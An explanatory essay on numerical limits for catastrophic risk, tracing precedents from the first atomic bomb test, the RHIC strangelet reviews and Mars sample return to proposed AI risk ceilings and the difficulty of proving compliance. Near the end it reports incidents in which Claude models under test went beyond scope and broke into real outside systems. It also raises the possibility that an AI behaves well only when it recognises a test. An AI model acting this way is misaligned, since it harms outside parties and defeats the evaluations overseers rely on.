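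Whatever its origin, the three-in-a-million figure suggests what risk Compton, a senior scientist, was prepared to accept. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing that risk against a world war, and HSE has said that people may find different risks tolerable in peace and war.

### The collider reviews of 1999 and 2000

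In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), and it could not cite a war to justify the risks. The machine would smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the public alarm to Frank Wilczek, a physicist who was trying to calm it. He answered fears that RHIC would create a black hole, but also mentioned that it might produce "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the idea.

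*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that some possible kinds of strangelet would be harmless, such as those that decay quickly or carry a positive charge. But a stable, negatively charged one would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei. It could grow, sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Both thought it extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds, and both also looked for evidence that did not depend on theory. Cosmic rays have been colliding with matter for billions of years, so if such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, astronomers should see the damage.

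Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the simplest version of this argument. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon would produce a fast-moving strangelet, which would probably break up in its next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on and might produce a slow one that survived. They therefore considered the rarer cases in which two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on in space:

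1. Let *p* be the chance that one such collision makes a dangerous strangelet. Over 10 billion years, about 10⁻⁴¹ × *p* of them would build up in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of thin gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* strangelets.
3. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars. Strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* of them a year, in explosions that look like supernovae.
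4. Such a galaxy has about five supernovae every thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed half as many again, so strangelets can't be destroying more than 0.0025 stars a year. That puts *p* below 10⁻¹⁹.
5. RHIC would produce about 20 billion collisions a year. The risk is therefore below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ (1 in 50 million) over a ten-year run.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. At the highest risk their argument allowed, RHIC would produce one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, and would more likely than not destroy the Earth.

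Brookhaven's own reviewers, who included Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, relied more on evidence from the Moon. The final version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, also considers whether a collision could tip empty space into a different state and destroy everything. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹, so the chance that it would be the first to cause such a change is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

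For strangelets, the Moon's survival gave much weaker limits. Kent read the first version, from 1999, as allowing a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 over ten years under the most cautious assumptions, yet the reviewers described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested how they might have made this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would have had practically no chance of surviving them all. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore strong evidence against near-certain disaster but very weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

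After Kent's criticism, the reviewers tightened the weakest limit to 1 in 100,000 and dropped the reassuring description. They now declined to say what upper limit would be acceptable, and based their case on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, had described ways both groups' limits could fail, but accepted that these did not affect the theoretical case.

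RHIC ran without destroying the Earth, but that doesn't show whether the limits were good enough, because a machine with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster would almost certainly have run safely too.

### How Kent reached 10⁻¹⁵

Kent converted each limit into expected deaths, using a world population of 6 billion. Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths over ten years, and the Brookhaven reviewers' limit of 1 in 100,000 allows up to 60,000. The risk would have to be below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to keep expected deaths below one.

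These figures are upper bounds on the expected deaths, not estimates, and Kent stressed that the true risk might be exactly zero. But if the bound is the only reassurance available, whoever approves the experiment has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. A 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing 6 billion people has the same expected deaths and, on the usual assumption that people are averse to risk, is at least as bad, so that bound was too weak to justify the experiment by itself.

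De Rújula, who led the review at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Smith's proposal to ignore abnormal outcomes is a more careful way to resist the argument, since a strangelet consuming the planet would be abnormal in a way that an ordinary cancer is not. However, this defence relies on physicists' understanding of what is normal, and physicists looked at the Moon and the stars to avoid relying on theory alone.

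Kent then derived a stricter limit from British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board expected operators to keep reducing the risk to the people most exposed until it fell below one in a million a year. Kent took a typical accident to kill about five people:

- 5 deaths × 10⁻⁶ a year = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year
- 5 × 10⁻⁶ / 6 billion people ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

This second argument is weaker than the comparison with 120 certain deaths. The Board's figure was a risk to each person, and the calculation turns it into a limit for a group, which depends on the group size chosen. Kent says the most exposed group could number from a few people to a few hundred. A group of 300 would give a limit of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a group of everyone on Earth would give one in a million again. The Board's upper limit was also ten times higher, at 1 in 100,000 a year. One in a million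 was the level at which operators could stop looking for improvements.

### One in a million for samples from Mars

Planners of missions to bring rocks back from Mars adopted the one-in-a-million threshold for a danger that might in principle affect the whole planet. Any living organisms in the samples might cause disease or crowd out life on Earth if they escaped. In a 1999 letter, John Rummel required the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle of 0.2 microns or more to be below one in a million.

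A study group that included Rummel reviewed the figure for the European Space Agency. Its report, the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), kept the probability but reduced the particle size to 0.01 microns, because biologists had found smaller organisms and virus-like particles. According to the report, the number was originally chosen because the public and governments already widely accepted it, and because it was strict enough to make engineers confront design problems and costs early.

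The group looked for support in other regulations. It listed limits on risk to individuals, including those of the FDA and HSE, and noted that they covered different harms and periods. Citing Kelly, the group found it "almost impossible to find a justification" for the one-in-a-million figure. It also mistakenly described one in a million as HSE's boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk, which is 1 in 10,000 for the public.

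Since nobody knew what a release from Mars would do, the group thought a better comparison was with rules that limit an event whose consequences are uncertain:

- Makers of surgical equipment aim for at most a one-in-a-million chance that a microbe survives on a sterilised item. American guidelines call this choice "strictly arbitrary".
- Aircraft regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours.
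- The International Atomic Energy Agency's target for a large release of radioactivity from a future reactor is one in a million per reactor per year.

These rules use the same number with different units. An airline fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have about 50 serious accidents at the historical rate. The Mars figure covers a whole mission. In the European version, it applies to the first 100 years after the samples leave Mars, an average risk of 10⁻⁸ a year.

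The one-in-a-million rule for Mars also limits the chance of a *release*, not of a disaster. To do serious damage, an organism would have to be in the sample, escape, survive, multiply, spread, and then cause disease or displace other species. If the chance of all this following a release were one in a million (an invented figure), the mission's risk of disaster would be one in a trillion. The European Science Foundation called its limit a "reduction factor" on a risk that it considered low but said nobody could calculate. The rule is therefore not a precedent for accepting a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

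A later review kept the requirement. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) reports that the reviewers called one in a million "a practical convention" and recommended research into whether recent pandemics had changed how much risk people would accept. The reviewers also wanted an immediate re-evaluation if a mission found signs of life on Mars before the samples came back.

### Is extinction worse than 8.3 billion deaths?

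Every limit so far counts only people who are alive now. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes the intuition that extinction would be a greater loss than all the deaths combined, because humanity's history, heritage and possible future would be lost too. It also distinguishes extinction from ordinary mortality in economic terms, because people can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but not if everyone dies.

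Kent roughly estimated how many future lives would be lost, assuming that 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for 100 years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives, or 10 million for each of the 10 billion people alive at one time. Counting future lives equally with present ones lowers Kent's limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² a year.

This step requires a view about whether it is bad for people never to exist. Kent counted these people but admitted that it is hard to say who bears the loss, since they would never be born. As a test, Kent asked whether it would be far worse if everyone died than if almost everyone did and the planet stayed habitable. The number of deaths is nearly the same, so anyone who thinks extinction would be far worse must care about what would have come afterwards. Those who disagree have little reason to accept the stricter limit.

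The result also depends on whether future lives count for less than present ones. In 1992 HSE noted that if an analyst discounts future benefits at 3 to 4% a year, preventing a death in 20 years is worth about half as much as preventing one now. At 3.5%, all of Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives would count for about 3 billion present ones, so including them would tighten the limit by less than a third instead of making it 10 million times stricter. HSE thought it was questionable to discount effects on unborn generations, and saw a case for valuing them equally on grounds of fairness.

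Anyone who counts future people also has to define the event precisely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes literal extinction, in which no human remains alive, from a catastrophe that kills billions. It points out that people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so some might survive the collapse of civilisation. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would cause 8.2 billion deaths, so a limit based on present deaths would be almost the same as for extinction. If the survivors recovered, a limit based on future lives could be millions of times looser for the catastrophe than for extinction. A rule that covered only extinction might exclude the more likely disaster.

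### Limits that forbid almost everything

*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) derives acceptable levels of extinction risk from three obligations to future people, such as fairness and keeping their options open. The resulting limits are all 10⁻²⁰ or lower. Kent puts the natural risk of extinction from a large asteroid at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year, at least 100 billion times higher than these limits. *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) notes that there is little research on what society should do once a risk exceeds an acceptable threshold.

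One objection to such limits is that nobody could show that an ordinary new technology meets them, so they would stop progress. The Mars planners faced a similar problem. One form of the precautionary principle forbids any activity that might do serious harm unless its supporters show there is no appreciable risk. The European Science Foundation concluded that following this rule would mean cancelling the mission, and recommended using the best available containment technology instead.

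Kent thought the objection was premature. Engineers already meet limits of one in a million for some hazards, and physicists could almost certainly have strengthened the case for RHIC with more theoretical work and cautious early experiments. His answer is reasonable for a collider, where a delay does relatively little harm and similar collisions have already occurred naturally. It is less convincing for technologies without a natural counterpart, where more research might not bring the estimated risk down to 10⁻¹⁵.

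A very strict limit can also leave the risk of extinction higher than it would otherwise be. Suppose a system for deflecting asteroids would cut the annual risk of extinction by one in a billion but had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction itself. A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ would forbid the system, even though it would prevent a thousand times more risk than it created. Kent accepted that benefits might justify a looser limit, and that a scientific discovery might one day save many lives. But in that case the people running the experiment should argue that the risk is worth taking rather than call it negligible.

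Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a looser rule, the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year would narrowly fail this test. Kent rejected the reasoning behind it, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not be excused on the grounds that far more people die of natural causes.

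Beckstead, Singer and Wage avoid a fixed limit and argue that we should reduce any extinction risk, however small, whenever we can do so at an acceptable cost. This resembles HSE's ALARP duty, and it would allow the asteroid system. But the acceptable cost depends on the value of future lives, so the earlier disagreement remains. *Democratising Risk* asks how researchers can avoid building their own assumptions into risk analyses that affect people who don't share their values. Kent wanted the public and independent experts to agree on acceptable limits well before any risky experiment, so that scientists would not have to choose a limit after calculating the risk.

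## What risk limits have been proposed for AI?

Few people have proposed a number for how much catastrophic risk from AI would be acceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has made the clearest proposal, which is to limit the chance of human extinction to about 1 in 100 million a year. Instead of numerical risk limits, AI companies mostly set limits on what a model can do, and the EU's code of practice lets them choose how much risk to accept.

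### Russell's ceiling on extinction

Russell gave the figure on 2 December 2025, in pretrial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and that a level humanity would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year".

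That limit is a hundred times stricter than HSE's one in a million and allows about 83 expected deaths a year. Each person's risk would add up to 1 in 1.4 million over 70 years, slightly below the FDA's lifetime limit for cancer risk.

Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year is at the top of Kent's range for the risk from large asteroids, which starts at 1 in a billion a year. If the true asteroid risk is at the bottom of that range, an AI industry that just met the ceiling would add ten times as much risk as asteroids do. Kent's objection to the "asteroid test" also applies here, since deaths from natural causes don't excuse artificial ones.

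Russell has also argued from nuclear power. The interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) quotes him as saying that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Requiring extinction to be 10 to 100 times rarer than a meltdown is a judgement. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill about 8 million times as many, and a neutral limit line would require it to be about 8 million times rarer.

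In the same interview, Russell concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The article lists company leaders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, such as 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10% from Google's Sundar Pichai, but these have no time period, so they aren't directly comparable with an annual limit. Russell's multiples match an annual risk of 0.1%, roughly equivalent to a 10% chance spread over a century.

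Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). That averages more than 1% a year, about a million times Russell's ceiling.

Russell wants different limits for different harms. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports an appeal to governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. In a January 2026 webinar, as summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Russell suggested that an AI system impersonating a human once a month might be acceptable. He also suggested that companies should have to prove compliance before deploying a system.

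### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants developers to calculate the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, but he hasn't set a maximum for it. He and three students call this probability the "Compton constant", after the odds of disaster that Arthur Compton reportedly accepted for the first atomic bomb test.

The news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* gives Compton's figure as slightly less than one in three million. Kent, who could not trace the figure to any calculation, gives it as three in a million, which is nine times higher.

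Tegmark calculated the danger from a highly advanced AI at 90%, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. That is 300,000 times the risk Compton was prepared to accept, based on Kent's version of the figure. Tegmark argues that it isn't enough for companies to say they feel good about safety, and that several companies agreeing on a method and publishing their results would create political pressure to act.

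Russell's ceiling limits the annual probability of extinction, whereas the Compton constant is the probability of losing control of an AI and is not an annual figure. Losing control need not lead to extinction. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often such systems are built and how often a loss of control ends in extinction. If one in ten losses of control ended in extinction, for example, Russell's ceiling would allow a 1 in 10 million chance per year of losing control.

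The idea of a numerical limit is older than either proposal. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, compared plans for regulating AI in its *FLI Governance Scorecard Figure* (2023) and noted whether each contained "quantitative risk bounds".

### The British figures in papers about AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite the UK nuclear regulator's limits of 1 in 10,000 and one in a million on the annual risk of death for a member of the public. They propose no number for AI and think regulators should ideally choose one.

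Regulators often set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. One survey found that the highest acceptable chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. Anyone borrowing such a limit for AI would have to choose among figures that differ by as much as a factor of 100,000.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats the nuclear figures from the earlier paper, but its discussion of acceptance criteria omits the limits for multiple deaths and shortens "the risk of death of a member of the public" to "the risk of death". A reader could take that to mean the chance that a plant kills anybody. If 100,000 people live near a plant and each faces a one-in-a-million annual risk, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year, so the two readings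 can differ greatly. When applied to AI, the shorter wording could lead readers to think that British regulators had already accepted a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

Both papers also cite a limit from American aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. This is closer to the kind of limit needed for AI, because it limits a disastrous event rather than one passenger's risk. The number of failures it allows grows with use. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly that rate would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

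### What companies and laws use instead

A **risk threshold** is a limit stated as a probability of a given harm, while a **capability threshold** is stated as something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risk, but they are only a stand-in for it. The risk also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society can defend itself.

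Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise the annual chance of a major biological attack by at most 1 in 10,000 (the figures are invented). If ten groups a year attempt such an attack, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. Analysts would work out what kind of help would raise a group's chance by that much, and the company would have to add safeguards before releasing a model that could provide it.

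Companies generally base their thresholds on what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues found in April 2026 that these thresholds mostly show that a harm is possible and often leave out how likely it is. Crossing one of Meta's thresholds leads to a decision such as not releasing the model, while Anthropic and OpenAI have a series of levels that each require stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company whose "risk thresholds" depend on whether its AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Despite their name, these thresholds include no probability. They also depend on what competitors have released, because a model can't uniquely enable something that another model already makes possible.

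The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the most advanced models to decide in advance what risk they will accept, estimate their model's risks, and compare the two. Their criteria must include a safety margin, in case tests miss some of the model's abilities, the model improves later, or users get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it further, halt deployment or recall the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' frameworks often lack the required margin.

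The code doesn't set an acceptable probability or require a company to use one. A risk estimate can be a range of probabilities and of damage in euros, a label such as "moderate", or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact". One company might call a 1 in 100 chance "unlikely" while another reserves the word for 1 in 100,000.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that 16 developers made in Seoul in 2024 all call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. The Seoul commitments ask companies to say when a severe risk would be intolerable, but let them do so in terms of a model's capabilities. The AI Act's one precise threshold is an amount of computation. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing a "systemic risk" and faces stricter rules.

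In the United States, Representative Ro Khanna proposed a federal agency for AI like those for nuclear power and aircraft. Khanna (2026) also wants to require companies to get certification that they can contain a model before they release it, with criminal penalties for those that don't. These proposals are not a bill, and they set no maximum probability of escape.

| Proposal or practice | What it covers | Highest permitted probability | Main precedent |
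|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million a year | Asteroids, nuclear meltdowns |
| Tegmark | Losing control of an all-powerful AI | None given | Compton's bomb-test figure |
| Koessler and colleagues | Harms to public safety and security | None given; regulators should set it | Nuclear power, aviation and others |
| Company frameworks | Dangerous capabilities | Usually none | Each company's own threat scenarios |
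| EU code | Systemic risks | None given; companies set criteria | General risk management |

### Does the old threshold fit AI?

When HSE argued for ignoring a one-in-a-million risk, it assumed that the activity had some benefit and that somebody was taking proper precautions. AI may bring much larger benefits than a chemical plant, and Koessler and colleagues accept that larger benefits can justify a looser limit. But somebody has to measure those benefits. Maritime regulators used company revenue as the measure, and borrowed an acceptable ratio of deaths to revenue from aviation. If the ratio were one death per billion dollars and AI companies earned a trillion dollars a year, the limit would allow 1,000 expected deaths a year. That is equivalent to a 1 in 8.3 million annual chance of extinction, about 12 times Russell's ceiling. The permitted risk would double whenever revenue doubled.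 Revenue also leaves out many scientific advances, and people who never use AI would bear the same risk of extinction as the companies' shareholders.

The one-in-a-million annual limit works fairly well for AI harms that affect people separately. If a chatbot with a billion users sometimes gave fatal medical advice, the limit would allow 1,000 deaths a year. A regulator might find that too many, but could count the deaths and compare the total with the limit. An event that kills thousands or billions at once needs a different kind of limit, for the same reasons that led HSE to add one for industrial accidents.

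AI is also harder to inspect than a nuclear plant, whose possible failures engineers can specify and bound. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can't do this for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in public defences. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before release, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about this internal use.

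HSE's framework also relies on being able to intervene after something goes wrong. A regulator can close most dangerous plants, and a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. But the company can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and it may be unable to shut down an AI that has escaped its control. This makes it useful to set the limit on losing control of an AI, as Tegmark does. Like the Mars planners' limit on a release, such a limit wouldn't require anyone to predict what would happen afterwards.

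Many of the risks that AI companies track involve deliberate attacks, and the UK's nuclear regulator does not apply its risk limits to security. An AI regulator that did the same might apply a risk limit to AI malfunctions but not to a terrorist's use of AI to design a weapon.

### Why some people want a number anyway

A company that releases a powerful model accepts some risk of serious harm, whether or not it states how much. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance would make it harder for the company to see the risk estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. It would also expose inconsistencies. A company that relied on capability thresholds alone might unknowingly tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic cyberattack but only a one-in-a-million chance of an equally deadly biological attack.

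A numerical limit also lets companies choose their own safeguards, so they can adopt a cheaper one without a regulator having to rewrite the rule.

According to Stellar Moments, Russell says that companies respond to such proposals by arguing that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so there shouldn't be one. Russell replies that nobody would accept this argument for nuclear power stations, medicines or aeroplanes. His reply is a good reason not to exempt companies just because compliance is difficult, but it doesn't show that a regulator could tell which companies had complied.

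Some critics doubt that the probability means anything. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, exposure to it, and vulnerability, and objects that "AI" is too vague to be the hazard. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies a related problem: analysts can't list every catastrophe that would need a probability. An estimate that covers only the foreseen ones will be too low by an unknown amount. A regulator could meet Benthall's objection by setting limits for narrower events, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, but that makes the second problem worse, because the limits cover only the events somebody thought to include.

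A number can also look more precise than the evidence behind it. An estimate of 3 in 10 million looks the same whether it comes from decades of accident records or from an expert's guess.

A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result. For a biological attack, the five stages might be having the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, preparing it as a weapon, and releasing it. Suppose an honest assessment gives a 10% chance of success at each stage, provided the earlier ones succeeded. The overall probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, which is ten times a one-in-a-million limit. If every assessor lowers the estimate to 5%, the result is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million, which is well within the limit. Splitting up the estimate therefore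 helps only if the assessors don't share a bias, and they are more likely to share one if the company chooses and pays them all.

These objections are stronger against using a risk estimate to pass or fail a model than against making a company publish one. Outsiders can challenge the five estimates if they can see them, whereas the label "moderate" gives them much less to challenge. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

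### Sharing one in a million among 20 developers

Because separate risks add up, any limit on a global catastrophe has to cover all developers together. To keep the total at one in a million a year, each of 20 companies could have only a twentieth:

10⁻⁶ / 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or 1 in 20 million.

Under Russell's ceiling, each company's share would be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 2 billion.

A company may have to divide its share again. With five major releases a year and four types of catastrophe to consider, a share of 5 × 10⁻⁸ leaves 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 1 in 400 million, for each type of catastrophe in each release. American regulators of rocket launches similarly once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same but let a launch with little toxic risk carry more risk from debris.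 An AI developer could likewise have one total to divide among hazards as it chose.

Equal shares are simple, but they depend on how many developers there are. If a twenty-first company entered the market, every other company's share would fall from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, and a company that had only just met its limit would exceed it without changing anything. A company could also nearly double its allowance by splitting in two. Shares based on how capable a company's models are would avoid this, but would give the largest allowance to whoever built the most dangerous systems. HSE gave up on a limit for a whole programme of nuclear reactors partly because of the same difficulty.

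Developers must also agree on what counts as their own risk. Many measure **marginal risk**, the amount by which a model increases risk compared with some baseline. Suppose 20 companies each have a model that would give a terrorist group the same help. If any one model were removed, the group could use another, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. The companies would then have used none of their risk budget, even if their models together had made an attack far more likely.

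The baseline can also move. If each new model adds 5% to the risk from the one before, every release looks like a small change, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was. Ziosi and colleagues call this a possible "boiling frog" effect.

A regulator could avoid both problems by requiring each developer to count every catastrophe to which its models might contribute, even if a competitor's model could have done the same. Several companies would then count some of the same catastrophes, so their combined total would overstate the overall risk. If each company stayed within its share, the overall risk would therefore still be within one in a million.

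But if only one company followed this rule, it would report a much higher risk than its competitors and could lose business as a result. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could each behave recklessly partly because they expect the others to. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for all companies. AI developers work in several countries, so no single national regulator could enforce a global budget.

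## Could anyone show that an AI system meets such a limit?

With present methods, nobody could show that a general-purpose AI system has less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Testing can't rule out risks that small, and any argument that the risk is below that limit has a much higher than one-in-a-million chance of containing a mistake. Older industries didn't establish all their figures by testing either, and regulators who wrote "one in a million" did not always mean the same kind of probability.

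### Four kinds of probability

HSE's figures for lightning and domestic gas come from counting deaths and dividing by the population. People can accept those figures without trusting a theory, although future rates may differ from past ones.

Serious reactor accidents are too rare to count, so engineers calculate their probability with fault trees, diagrams that trace how one failure could lead to another. In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut itself down, but the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 attempts. The chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 10 million a year.

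That multiplication is valid only if whatever stops the pumps doesn't also disable the shutdown system. Engineers call failures with a shared cause "common mode failures". For instance, two identical electric backup pumps will both stop in a power cut, so an assessor may insist that one of them run on steam.

Engineers use judgement to fill the many gaps in reliability records. HSE therefore warned against taking a calculated one in a million "in a literal sense". The figure meant a chance about a hundred times lower than risks people can judge from experience, such as dying on the roads this year.

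The FDA's figure is an upper bound. No experiment could check it at the doses it covers.

A fourth kind of probability holds only within a mathematical model of the world. An engineer might prove that a robot will hit someone less than once in a million hours if people move as the model assumes. If people move differently, the robot can be dangerous even though the proof is correct.

### Three million years without a failure

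A counted frequency would be the most convincing evidence, but it takes a very long record. Suppose a system has the same chance of causing a catastrophe every year. To be 95% confident that this chance is below one in a million, a tester can reason as Mantel and Bryan did about mice without tumours. The clean record must last *n* years, long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

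(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3 million.

As a rule of thumb, the tester needs about three divided by the limit:

| Limit per year | Years of operation needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million (Russell's ceiling) | 300 million |

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles safely, and infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. The record only barely justifies "probably", because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving its first million miles without a failure.

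Counting can work for some AI systems, such as driverless cars. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo's taxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than people had on the same roads. Crashes are common enough to count, and testing can continue after one happens. But at an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, those miles amount to only about 1,500 years of continuous driving, about a two-thousandth of the 3 million years in the table.

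### Why a million copies don't help much

An AI company can't rely on running 3 million copies of a model for one year as a shortcut, because the calculation treats each copy's year as a separate trial, and copies of one model have the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would make every copy dangerous in some situation that has not come up yet. If the situation doesn't come up during the test year either, the chance of such a flaw is still 1 in 100, even after 3 million copies have run for a year without a failure.

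Running more copies of the system doesn't shorten the test, even if they fail independently, as long as the limit covers all of them together. If any of a million copies could cause the catastrophe, each copy's share of a one-in-a-million annual limit is one in a trillion. Testing for a risk that small takes 3 trillion copy-years, or 3 million years with a million copies running.

A recent incident shows how failures cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of the 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Failures occurred in about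 a fifth of the runs because the copies of the model shared a tendency that the test brought out, not because rare accidents struck copies at random.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. All four happened in tests that the same partner had built. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, which was a common mode failure in the testing itself.

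A clean record is also only as reliable as the search for failures. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, in which the models also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. But the scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, so in most transcripts the model probably had no chance to break into anything. In the British test, the rate was about 1 in 5. The two investigations didn't count exactly the same kind of behaviour, but the gap between the rates comes largely from which runs an analyst includes.

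Even a long and well-searched record may not apply to the future. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people might drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. More worryingly, an AI might recognise tests and behave well only during them. More tests of the same kind would then provide no further evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

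Since nobody can wait 3 million years, a developer has to argue that its system is safe, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the claimed risk is tiny. In words, their formula is:

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm, if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm, if flawed)

"Sound" and "flawed" describe the safety argument. A safety report gives only the chance of harm if its own argument is sound. Suppose that figure is 10⁻⁹, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that harm would then have a 1 in 100 chance of happening:

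0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁵

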